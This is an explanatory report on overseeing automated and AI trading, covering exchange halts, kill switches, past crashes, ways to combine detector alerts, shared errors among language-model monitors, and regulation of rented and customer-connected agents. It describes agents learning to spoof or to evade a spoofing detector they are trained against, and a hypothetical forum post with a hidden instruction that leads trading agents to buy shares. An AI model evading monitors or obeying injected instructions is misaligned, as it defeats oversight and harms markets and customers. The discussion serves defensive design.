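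| **Exchange kill switch** | One member's orders go past a preset limit, or the member asks for help | The exchange cancels that member's orders and refuses new ones |

For a large company's share that has averaged $10.00, the band runs from $9.50 to $10.50. Nobody can trade outside it, so a faulty agent that bids $14 cannot buy at that price. If trading pauses, the exchange that lists the company collects orders and reopens trading with an auction.

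A halt helps only if buyers return during it, and the prospect of one can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide halts after falls of 5% and 7%. On two of the first four trading days, investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and both halts took effect each day. The regulator then suspended the system. Trading agents could also learn to sell ahead of a halt, even if no one had told them what a halt is.

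### 6 May 2010: one market pauses, another continues

US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010. The staff of the SEC and the CFTC reconstructed what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. It had set its program to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and quickly traded them back and forth. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

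At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software stopped futures trading for five seconds because further trades threatened to push the price down too far. When trading resumed, buyers had returned, and the price soon began to recover. Five seconds was too short for most people to react, so automated systems must have done much of the early buying.

Share trading continued during the pause because price bands did not exist yet and the index had not fallen far enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Many firms' programs had already stopped because prices had moved past internal limits. Staff then had to decide whether the data was reliable and how much more risk their firm could take. Some firms quoted worse prices, and others left the market.

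Sell orders kept arriving, and in some shares the only bids left were for a cent or so. Market makers had entered these bids to meet their duty to quote a price and never expected them to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

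The futures pause did not necessarily push the selling into shares, since firms had begun to withdraw before it. But pausing futures alone can make buying shares riskier for market makers, who often sell futures to offset the risk. US market-wide halts now cover shares, options and share-index futures together.

### 24 August 2015: halts that cause more halts

Regulators introduced price bands after the 2010 crash, but the bands disrupted trading on 24 August 2015. Share prices fell sharply at the open that day after heavy losses in China, and the bands caused 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff.

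Most of the securities involved were exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade as a single share. A market maker prices such a fund by adding up the prices of its holdings. Suppose a fund holds ten shares in equal value and four of them are not trading. If those four could reopen at anything from their last price to 20% below it, the fund's value is uncertain by 8%. The market maker also cannot sell the four shares to offset the risk of buying the fund. It can protect itself only by bidding much less or not bidding at all.

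Many shares opened late that morning, and halts stopped trading in others. Bids for the funds became scarce, and fund prices fell to the limits of their price bands, which paused trading in the funds as well. One fund that holds equal amounts of every company in the S&P 500 fell by more than 40% at its lowest point, while the index fell by about 5%.

If a fund reopened at an unreasonably low price, the new price band formed around that price, and the recovery could then hit the upper limit and cause another halt. The rule was meant to prevent bad prices, but these repeated halts slowed the recovery. Exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

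Each halt followed its rule, but the rules treated each security separately. The market makers who kept prices in line needed all the securities to be trading at once. An AI market maker would have the same problem, and a better forecast would only partly make up for the missing prices.

### When every firm switches off

A firm's kill switch protects the firm. The market makers that paused in May 2010 had good reasons to do so, since their data might have been wrong and they could have lost a great deal by buying in a crash. But pausing becomes a problem for the whole market when many firms do it at once for the same reasons.

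Suppose ten market makers trade a share priced at $10.00. Each bids for 1,000 shares at each one-cent step below that, so the market can absorb 10,000 shares at each price. Three firms switch off their systems if the price falls by 4 cents, four if it falls by 6 cents, and the last three if it falls by 10 cents.

1. A fund sells 50,000 shares. The first 40,000 take the price down 4 cents, and three firms switch off.
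2. The market can now absorb only 7,000 shares per cent, so the last 10,000 take the price down to $9.94. Four more firms switch off.
3. A second fund sells 50,000 shares. The three remaining firms buy at most 15,000 on the way down to $9.90, and then they switch off too.
4. At least 35,000 shares have no buyer at any price.

Without the switches, the same ten firms would have absorbed both sales at $9.90 or above. No firm would have found the problem by testing its switch alone, because each switch worked as designed and the other nine market makers would easily have filled the gap.

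A kill switch removes a market maker's bids but leaves everyone else free to sell. A trading halt stops buyers and sellers together, and an auction can then match the accumulated orders. Exchanges therefore have good reason to pause a falling share before most firms reach their private limits. In the example, a pause after a 3-cent fall would have kept all ten firms in the market, but real shares move that much throughout the day, and an exchange could not halt trading each time.

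Firms can also make their switches less abrupt. An agent could first halve its order sizes, then stop taking on new risk while it closes its existing positions, and cancel everything only if its losses continue. This would not suit every emergency. Knight Capital's own router was sending the bad orders, so a gradual response would only have increased the losses. A firm therefore has to decide whether its own agent or the market is behaving strangely, which may be hard in the first few seconds.

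Exchange kill switches create a similar choice. If an exchange cuts off a member that supplies a fifth of all bids, the faulty orders stop, but the market also loses a fifth of its bids. Breeden's idea of a market-wide guardrail against faulty AI models would face this problem on a much larger scale. Switching off only the AI agents could remove many of the buyers in the middle of a crash. It would also require identifying the agents that rely on the faulty model, which neither the US customer code nor the algorithm codes that European firms devise themselves would reveal. Halting all trading avoids both problems, but it also stops the people and programs that were trading sensibly.

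## Combining signals from the three levels

A firm's detector may flag a trading agent that the regulator's detector does not. Someone then has to decide whether the two results together justify stopping the agent. Kurshan and colleagues suggest joining detectors into ensembles but do not work out a rule for combining their results. The choice of rule matters a lot because manipulation is rare.

Suppose one trading record in 1,000 is manipulative, so a million records contain 1,000 real cases. The model-level detector catches 90% of them, the firm's 80% and the regulator's 70%. Each also flags 1% of innocent records. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a miss by one detector does not make a miss by another more likely.

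### Counting alerts

The simplest rule is to investigate a record if any detector flags it. If detector $i$ has recall $r_i$ and false-positive rate $f_i$, this any-alert rule has

$$\text{recall} = 1-\prod_i (1-r_i), \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = 1-\prod_i (1-f_i)$$

A rule that flags a record when any of the three detectors flags it misses a case only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% of the time. But the rule also flags almost 3% of the innocent records, which outnumber the real cases by 999 to one.

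A majority vote requires alerts from at least two of the three detectors. Its recall is

$$r_1r_2(1-r_3)+r_1(1-r_2)r_3+(1-r_1)r_2r_3+r_1r_2r_3 = 0.902$$

| Rule | Real cases caught, of 1,000 | Innocent records flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best single detector** | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| **Any alert** | 994 | 29,671 | 3% |
| **Two of three** | 902 | 298 | 75% |
| **All three** | 504 | 1 | 99.8% |

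The vote catches as many cases as the best detector alone, with about a thirtieth of the false alerts. At half an hour per alert, staff would need about 600 hours to review the vote's alerts and more than 15,000 hours for the any-alert rule's.

Checks can also run one after another. If each check can reject an order on its own, a bad order reaches the market only when all of them pass it, so the arithmetic is the same as for the any-alert rule. This suits order checks because a sensible limit on size or price rarely rejects a legitimate order. In an investigation, however, each desk often has to find a record suspicious before sending it to the next desk. This follows the all-three rule, and about half of the real cases are dropped.

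Adding a detector can make the any-alert rule worse. When Nandi and colleagues combined three detectors under this rule in TradeGauntlet, they caught no more of the evasive strategies than with their learned detector alone, but false alerts on a large market maker rose from 15 to 23 of 100 sessions.

### Weighing the evidence

A vote gives every detector the same weight, although an alert from a good detector is stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio measures that strength: how much more often a detector gives this result for a manipulative record than for an innocent one. If the errors are independent, the logarithms of the ratios can simply be added:

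$$\log\frac{P(M\mid a)}{P(I\mid a)}=\log\frac{P(M)}{P(I)}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(a_i\mid M)}{P(a_i\mid I)}$$

Here $M$ means manipulative, $I$ means innocent, and $a_i$ is the result from detector $i$. With logarithms to base 10, the sum starts at −3.00, because the odds are one in 999 before any detector has run. The results then add these weights:

| Detector | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | +1.95 | −1.00 |
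| **Firm** | +1.90 | −0.69 |
| **Regulator** | +1.85 | −0.52 |

If the model's and firm's detectors raise alerts and the regulator's does not, the total is about +0.3, or odds of roughly 2 to 1, and the chance of manipulation is 69%. If the firm's and regulator's detectors raise the alerts instead, the chance is only 36%, because the model's detector, the best of the three, found nothing. A vote would treat the two records alike because each has two alerts. An investigator who opened only the records with a chance above 50% would catch 846 cases, and 81% of the alerts would be real.

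Adding weights also suits signals that arrive at different times. A model-level alert raises the estimated chance of manipulation to 8% within milliseconds, which might justify slowing the agent down. If the firm's detector then also raises an alert, the estimate rises to 88% and the firm could switch the agent off. A majority vote could not have stopped the trading before this second alert. Final US audit-trail records arrive five days later, and if the regulator's detector finds nothing in them, the estimate falls to 69%.

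The formula gives badly wrong results when detectors are not independent. Suppose the firm installs a copy of the model's detector. The copy always gives the same result as the original, so it adds no evidence, but the formula counts each alert twice and gives an 89% chance of manipulation when the true figure is 8%.

### Combiners that learn

A trained combiner can correct for such overlap. In stacking, developers run the detectors on labelled records and then train another model on the scores, often a logistic regression:

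$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+w_2s_2+w_3s_3)}}$$

The inputs $s_i$ are the detectors' scores, and training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. If two detectors are nearly identical, the combiner can split one detector's weight between them. The developers should train the combiner on records that the detectors have not trained on. Otherwise, a detector that has memorised its training examples will look far more reliable than it is.

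Stacking needs labelled cases of manipulation, which are scarce. Suppose a regulator has 20 confirmed cases and at least one detector caught each of them. The regulator can then be 95% confident only that the detectors together miss less than about 14% of cases. Even that estimate is too optimistic if the 20 cases came to light through the detectors' own alerts. A case that every detector missed would not be on the list, so the combined system would appear to catch everything. Whistleblowers, complaints and random inspections are therefore useful sources of labels even if they produce few cases.

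A mixture of experts changes the weights from record to record:

$$\hat p(x)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,p_i(x), \qquad \sum_i g_i(x)=1$$

Each detector gives a probability $p_i$, and a separate model, the gate, calculates the weights $g_i$ from the features of record $x$. Suppose false bids in a share help someone profit from a futures contract. The firm has records of both products, but the regulator's share records don't cover the futures contract. The gate might give the model's detector a weight of 0.2, the firm's 0.7 and the regulator's 0.1. If their probabilities are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.70.

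The gate helps only if the record contains information about which detector to rely on. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested a similar idea by training routers to send each question to the language model most likely to answer it correctly. On a mixed set of questions, the best single model scored 92.3%, and perfect routing would have scored 96.7%. None of the four routers clearly beat the best single model, and one chose that model every time. Trading records may be easier to route, since the products and accounts show which level has the more complete data. A firm could write this into the gate as fixed rules and use its few labels for something else.

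### Cases that every detector misses

The any-alert rule's 99.4% recall depends heavily on independence. Suppose that 5% of manipulative records are invisible to all three detectors, perhaps because the manipulation uses social media posts instead of orders. If the detectors perform as before on the other 95%, the any-alert rule misses

$$0.05 + 0.95\times 0.006 = 5.6\%$$

of cases, about nine times as many as before. Adding a fourth detector with 90% recall would have reduced the original 0.6% to 0.06%. Here it reduces 5.6% only to 5.1%, because the new detector has the same blind spot.

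Testing each detector separately might not reveal this. If the detectors did slightly better on the visible cases, their overall recalls could still be 90%, 80% and 70%, and the any-alert rule would miss 5.2% of cases.

For two detectors with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate at which both miss is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to study language models that check the same claims. In the trading example, the model's and firm's detectors would both miss 2% of cases if they were independent. A correlation of only 0.25 raises that to 5%. The upper limit is 10%, where the firm's detector misses everything that the model's detector misses.

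With three or more detectors, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them miss the same case. With the example's miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, every pair could be exactly independent and all three detectors could still miss the same 2% of cases, rather than the 0.6% expected if all three were independent. Chen proves the general point and finds a large gap in practice. All 67 language models in one comparison failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote or router that selects one of the models' answers can be right on those problems.

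Voting loses much of its value for the same reason. The classical argument for it, by Condorcet in 1785, is that a majority becomes almost certainly right as the number of voters grows, provided that each is better than chance and they err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is roughly

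$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they had access to the correct answers. The models are now old and the sentences were often ambiguous, though ambiguity explained only a small part of the gap. At the same correlation, three trading detectors would be worth 1.7.

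### Why detectors fail together

Oversight at all three levels may use language models rented from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models more often gave the same wrong answer if they shared a developer or architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. A list of suppliers may not reveal such similarities. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

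Buying detectors from different suppliers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, the correlation between their errors was lower for different families (0.26 rather than 0.36), but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the correlation was also lower, but the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy mattered at least as much as independence, so a regulator choosing a second detector should prefer the more accurate one if the alternative's only advantage is a different supplier.

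Even separately built models may have learned from much of the same text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Spoofing detectors are also at risk of sharing training data, because developers have so few real examples of spoofing. If the detectors at all three levels are trained on spoofing from the same simulator, they will probably miss the same real spoofers. The proposal by Kurshan and colleagues makes this more likely because it places variations of the same two detectors at every level.

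A detector that performs well on manipulative orders overall may perform badly on those that earlier checks let through. Suppose that 60 of 100 manipulative orders are crude and 40 are subtle. The firm's check blocks all the crude orders and half of the subtle ones, so its recall is 80%. The exchange's detector catches 90% of crude orders and 40% of subtle ones, so its recall is 70% in tests on the full mix. In practice, the exchange receives only the 20 subtle orders that the firm missed and catches 8 of them. The other 12 escape, twice the 6 predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. An earlier check can even make a later alert impossible, as Nandi and colleagues proved for limits on order quantity.

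Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without labels. An overseer could ask a language-model monitor to judge two opposite claims separately, such as that a trader placed its bids before selling and that it placed them after. If the monitor accepts both, it must be wrong about one. If two monitors accept both claims, they share an error. Across the tests of models' written answers, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It misses cases where both monitors accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Older methods that estimate error rates from how often detectors agree are no substitute, since most assume that the detectors' errors are independent.

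### Training an agent on the alert

An alert can be evidence about an agent or safety feedback that changes the agent, but using it as feedback makes it weaker evidence. An agent guided by a spoofing detector's score, as in Byrd's experiment, can lower that score either by trading honestly or by manipulating in a way the detector does not recognise, and the score alone does not favour honest trading.

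After enough of this training, honest and manipulative agents will both rarely trigger the model's detector. In the table of weights above, the absence of an alert from this detector subtracted 1.00 from the evidence of manipulation. That weight was correct when the detector raised no alert for 99% of innocent records but only 10% of manipulative ones. If it now raises no alert for nearly all records of both kinds, the correct weight is close to zero. The any-alert rule then relies on the other two detectors, which together catch 94% of cases, compared with 99.4% for all three before. If the firm's detector is a broader version of the one used in training, it may have lost much of its value too, and recall could fall towards the regulator's 70%.

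Selection can do the same damage without any training on the score. Suppose a firm retrains an agent each time it fails a spoofing test and launches the first version that passes. If every version still spoofs and each has an independent 10% chance of evading the detector, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the first ten will pass. The firm's records would show that the launched version passed its test, so validators also need to know how many versions failed.

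Someone therefore has to keep at least one detector out of the agent's development. The regulator is a natural choice, because the firm cannot run the regulator's detector as often as it likes. But every alert that the regulator explains to the firm gives the developers something to train against. Withholding the explanation would preserve the detector but leave a harmful agent uncorrected, which is rarely a good trade-off. It makes more sense to explain the alert, expect the detector to become less effective, and retrain it on new examples, as Wang and Wellman did against their adaptive manipulator.

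### Citigroup's filters on 2 May 2022

In May 2022, a series of real checks faced an order thousands of times too large. A human trader at Citigroup's London business made the error, not an AI system. The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces it through the bank's systems:

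| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Entered by the trader** | 349 | $444 billion |
| **Blocked by fixed limits** | 58 | $248 billion |
| **Passed on to the trading system** | 291 | $196 billion |
| **Refused by the trading system** | 7 | $7 billion |
| **Accepted for trading** | 284 | $189 billion |
| **Suspended after trading began** | 242 | $163 billion |
| **Sold before the trader cancelled** | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

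The checks kept most of the basket from the market, but the $1.4 billion sold was 24 times what the trader had intended. A leading index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Citigroup was also lucky that the program handling the orders spread them across the day, so it had executed only small parts of them when the trader cancelled the basket after about 14 minutes. An order to sell everything at once would have left much less time for suspensions.

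The fixed limits all applied to one stock at a time, so none covered the total value of the basket. They blocked any single order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but the 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million. A limit on the whole basket would have stopped them all. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the bank had not extended it to London.

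London did have a $100 million warning for whole baskets, which traders could override. One missing data feed weakened both this warning and the trader's own check. Without a price from the feed, the order screen used −1, so the value field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected apart from the sign. The basket warning could not calculate a value either, and showed only a message that market data was missing. Anyone who assumed the two checks were independent would have badly underestimated the chance of both failing.

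The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the system produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that displayed 18 at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll to the bottom of the list to read that warning. Sixty-five of the alerts were fixed blocks, and the trader overrode the other 646 with one click. A final window then showed the correct total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The any-alert rule is at its worst in a case like this, where the system raised the right alert along with hundreds of others and nothing required the trader to read it.

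Monitoring staff did no better. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and the covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts before anyone could read them. That team e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket and followed up four hours later.

The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one by one and never tested how an order flowed through all of them. Such a test could have sent a huge basket through with the data feed switched off and counted the orders that came out at the end. Multiplying the systems' separate pass rates would not have given the same answer. The PRA and the FCA fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

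### Adding up figures that firms keep secret

Citigroup owned all the systems its basket passed through, but a regulator that wants to combine signals from competing firms faces a further problem, because each firm's positions and strategies are valuable secrets. In *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) showed how firms could calculate a joint total without revealing their own figures to anyone, including the regulator.

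Suppose the regulator wants to know how many shares of a company the agents at three firms would sell in total if the price fell by 5%. Each pair of firms secretly agrees on a large random number, called a mask. One firm in the pair adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True figure** | 40,000 | 70,000 | 25,000 | 135,000 |
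| **Mask shared by A and B** | +500,000 | −500,000 | | 0 |
| **Mask shared by A and C** | +200,000 | | −200,000 | 0 |
| **Mask shared by B and C** | | +900,000 | −900,000 | 0 |
| **Figure sent** | 740,000 | 470,000 | −1,075,000 | 135,000 |

The regulator adds up the figures that the firms send, and the masks cancel. In general, firm $i$ sends

$$y_i = x_i+\sum_{j>i}r_{ij}-\sum_{j<i}r_{ji} \pmod p$$

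where $x_i$ is its true figure and $r_{ij}$ is the mask it shares with firm $j$. The last part means that the arithmetic wraps around at a large number $p$, as hours do on a clock. Every possible value of $y_i$ is then equally likely, so a single firm's message reveals nothing about its true figure.

The same method can combine alerts. Each firm could send a 1 if its detector flagged a particular share between 10:00 and 10:05, and a 0 otherwise. A total of two would satisfy the two-of-three rule, but nobody outside would know which firms had raised the alerts. Firms could also send log-likelihood ratios, since these are combined by adding them.

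This simple version has practical weaknesses. If firm C's systems fail before it sends its figure, the other two messages add up to 1,210,000, a meaningless total. More complex versions can recover from a missing firm, and a regulator would need one in a crisis. Firms can also work together to expose a competitor. Once A and C know that the total is 135,000, they can subtract their combined 65,000 and find that B would sell 70,000.

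### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects firm B by making the published total slightly wrong. A method satisfies it if, for any two sets of data $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one entry, and any set of possible results $T$,

$$P[\mathcal A(D)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal A(D')\in T]$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the calculation including its random noise, and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. When $\varepsilon$ is small, changing B's figure barely changes the probability of any result, so A and C can't infer that figure with confidence. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for judging whether products provide this protection.

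A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one entry can change the total. If each firm reports between 0 and 100,000 shares and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the scale is 100,000 and the typical error (standard deviation) is about 141,000 shares. If three firms hold a total of 135,000 shares, the error is larger than the total and the result is useless. For 300 firms with the same average figure, the total is 13.5 million and the error is about 1%.

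Firms may not trust anyone else to add that noise. If each of the 300 firms adds enough noise to protect itself, the typical error rises to about 18% of the total. Frequent reports also weaken the protection, because fresh noise averages out over repeated reports. In the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so a total published every minute of a US trading day with $\varepsilon$ set to 1 would have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 390, which is practically no protection. The continuous telemetry that Kurshan and colleagues want is therefore much harder to protect than a daily figure.

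In *Differentially Private Secure Multi-Party Computation for Federated Learning in Financial Applications*, Byrd and Polychroniadou (2020) simulated firms training a shared detector of credit card fraud. Each firm trained a small model on its own transactions, added masks and noise to the model's weights, and sent them to a server. The server averaged the weights and returned the result for another round. Only 492 of the 284,807 transactions in the full data set were fraudulent, so a firm working alone might have had no examples of fraud. With moderate noise, the shared detector was about as accurate as one trained without protection. Stronger noise eventually ruined its accuracy, though adding more firms allowed more noise. Thirty rounds with 100 firms would have taken about four seconds.

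This could help with the shortage of labels, since firms could train a shared combiner on all their confirmed cases of manipulation. The experiment was easier than that task because every simulated firm drew its transactions from the same data set, while real trading firms differ in what they trade and how. Card fraud also produces labels fairly quickly because customers notice payments they did not make, but someone who traded against a spoofer may never find out.

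### What the regulator can no longer do

A regulator that receives only a noisy total of 13.5 million shares can learn that many agents are likely to sell together, but not which firms would sell. It also cannot tell whether 300 firms would each sell 45,000 shares, or 135 would each sell 100,000 and the rest none. It can warn the whole market or prepare for a trading halt, but to restrict the riskiest agents it would have to use its legal powers to ask firms for identified records.

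The regulator also cannot check whether a firm reported its true figure. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend random examinations and penalties, as with any other regulatory report. They also argue that firms would have less reason to lie, because an honest figure reveals nothing about them. This holds for firms that want to protect trade secrets, but a firm with a large position would still have a reason to report a smaller one if a high total could lead to tighter limits for everyone.

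Totals across firms are much better for detecting herding than manipulation, because adding the data together removes the link between one firm's trades and another firm's cancelled bids. The customer codes in the US audit trail preserve that link, but they give firms less privacy than totals do, because the regulator still receives every order.

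## Dividing responsibility between model suppliers, firms and regulators

An alert has no effect until somebody acts on it, so model suppliers, firms and regulators each need to know which problems they have to fix. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, tried to set out these responsibilities in detail for automated trading but gave up after almost five years.

### Regulation AT

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required trading firms, the clearing brokers that guarantee their trades, and exchanges to limit order sizes and message rates. All three would also have had to be able to cancel a faulty program's orders.

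The argument for three sets of controls was that the trading firm, the clearing broker and the exchange have different knowledge and incentives. The firm knows what its program is supposed to do. The broker has to pay if the firm can't, so it has a strong reason to be careful. The exchange receives every order, including those from a firm whose own checks have failed.

Trading firms and brokers objected to the cost of running similar limits at three levels. Many customers also sent orders straight to the exchange, so their clearing brokers could not check them first. The CFTC partly accepted these objections in November 2016. Its revised proposal kept the exchange's controls but required only one other set, at either the trading firm or the clearing broker. It also exempted firms that traded fewer than 20,000 contracts a day on average.

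The fiercest dispute was over source code. The 2015 version would have required trading firms to keep their code, including past versions, and to give it to the CFTC or the Justice Department on request, like an ordinary business record. The agencies would not have needed a subpoena, which a firm can contest in court.

J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, and many trading firms considered government access to trading source code an unacceptable risk to intellectual property. Code can reveal a firm's future trades as well as its past ones, and a government store of trading strategies would be an obvious target for hackers. Timothy Massad, the chairman, argued that investigators might need the code to reconstruct a market disruption and that the agency already protected other confidential records. The 2016 version of the proposal required the commissioners to approve each demand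 for code, either by subpoena or by a procedure called a special call. Giancarlo voted against it because a special call still avoided the subpoena process.

Both sides had a point, but an investigator would learn much less from the code of a learning agent than from the code of a 2015 program. An investigator reading the code of Byrd's agent, for example, would not have discovered that it had learned to spoof. For a language-model agent, the firm's own code may be little more than a prompt and a connection to somebody else's model.

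### Why principles replaced it

The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT in June 2020 and adopted three principles for exchanges that December. The principles require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, to put all electronic orders through their own pre-trade controls, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. They do not set numerical limits, create a source code repository or impose direct duties on trading firms, although clearing brokers have separate duties to screen orders.

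The CFTC reasoned that exchanges know their markets and can update a control much faster than an agency can rewrite a rule. Many firms and exchanges had also adopted such controls on their own since 2015. But the CFTC expected that exchanges' existing practices might already comply, and critics on the commission, including Rostin Behnam, objected that the principles therefore added very little.

A principle also leaves it unclear how much control is enough until something goes wrong. An exchange earns fees from trading volume, so it has some reason to be lenient with its busiest customers. And it can't detect a problem that involves another exchange's order book.

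The CFTC still takes a principles-based approach to regulation. Its current chairman emphasised this approach and closer alignment with the SEC in a March speech, according to Giancarlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) in *CFTC Chairman Michael Selig Unveils the Agency’s Comprehensive Regulatory Agenda*. Giancarlo chaired the agency himself before joining a law firm.

### Who answers for a rented model

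Regulation AT was based on the assumption that a trading firm had the code it traded with, but EU law also allows for firms that don't. Under RTS 6, the EU's rules for algorithmic trading, a firm stays fully responsible when it buys or rents its trading software, and it must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. According to Ren and colleagues, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, also said in a February 2026 briefing that firms are fully responsible for third-party algorithms and that its expectations about governance and explainability extend to AI.

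If a rented model spoofs, the firm can't defend itself by blaming the supplier. This rule is sensible because supervisors know whom to approach, and because the firm chose the model, controls its access to the market and keeps the profit. But the firm can only partly inspect the model it is responsible for.

| The firm needs to know | What it can find out alone | What the supplier could add |
|---|---|---|
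| **Has the model changed?** | Whether its answers to a fixed set of tests have shifted | Whether the weights, filters or hidden instructions changed |
| **What did it learn from?** | Whether it can recall particular past prices or events | The sources and dates of the training data |
| **How often does it fail?** | Failures in the firm's own tests and trading | Failures that other customers have reported |
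| **Who else trades with it?** | Almost nothing | The number of financial customers, and perhaps how they use it |
| **Why did it choose this trade?** | The model's written reasons | Signals from inside the model |

Rare failures show how much the third row matters. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 trading decisions. A firm that tests it 3,000 times has a 74% chance of missing the mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Once the model is in use, a firm that makes 200 decisions a day would see the mistake about once every 50 days and might well put it down to bad luck. If 500 firms use the model in the same way, it makes the mistake about ten times a day. Only the supplier could notice that these mistakes all come from the same fault, and it would need its customers to report them.

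A firm can try to get the missing information by contract, asking for a fixed version, notice of changes and a right to audit. A large bank may succeed, while a small fund usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, strengthens the firm's bargaining position by requiring contracts for technology behind critical functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. These rights were written with data centres and software services in mind, and an auditor still can't identify a trading strategy by inspecting a language model's weights.

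### When the customer brings the agent

Retail brokers have made it even harder to divide responsibility. On 27 May 2026 the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent to a brokerage account to trade shares. It later added options, and on 1 July it confirmed that cryptocurrency would be next. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the brokers Public and SoFi and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched their own products between the end of March and the end of June.

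Robinhood limits the agent to a dedicated account, notifies the customer of every trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent at any time. But it classifies the agent as a third-party tool that it does not control, supervise or audit. Its disclosures put all the risk of the agent's trades on the customer. Once account data reaches the AI provider, the provider's terms govern it.

The broker has the orders but not the prompt, the memory or the model. Customers have no compliance staff or validators to review the prompt they hold, and probably no way to test an update. Because notifications arrive after the trade, they can help the customer prevent later mistakes but can't stop a mistaken trade that has already gone through.

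Suppose an agent reads an investment forum post containing a hidden instruction to buy shares in a small company, and buys $1,500 worth. The order comes from the right account through the approved connection and is far too small to break any limit. If 20,000 customers use agents that read the same post and do the same, they buy $30 million of a share that may normally trade $10 million a day, but no single account looks unusual. A broker could notice the pattern if it groups orders by the type of agent behind them, but if the customers are spread across five brokers, each would see only part of it.

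The broker that sends these orders to an exchange still has to run the checks in the SEC's Market Access Rule. Those checks would catch an agent that tries to buy a thousand times too much, but not one that someone has deceived.

India's securities regulator has made the opposite choice, treating the broker as the principal and the algorithm's provider as the broker's agent, so a broker can't describe a provider's program as somebody else's tool. India's rules have a gap too, because investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only above a certain order rate, and a language-model agent could easily trade more slowly than that.

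### What lawmakers asked the SEC

On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about these products and asked for a reply by 31 July. According to Finder, the lawmakers worry that the third-party label could let brokers avoid normal investor protections. They also warn that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades.

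The letter asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an investment adviser. This matters because a US adviser owes clients duties of care and loyalty, while a software company mostly owes them whatever is in its contract. An agent that picks shares for a particular customer's circumstances does much the same work as an adviser, but one that only carries out the customer's instruction to buy an index fund every Friday does not. The same general-purpose agent can do both, so a test based on the product will be hard to write.

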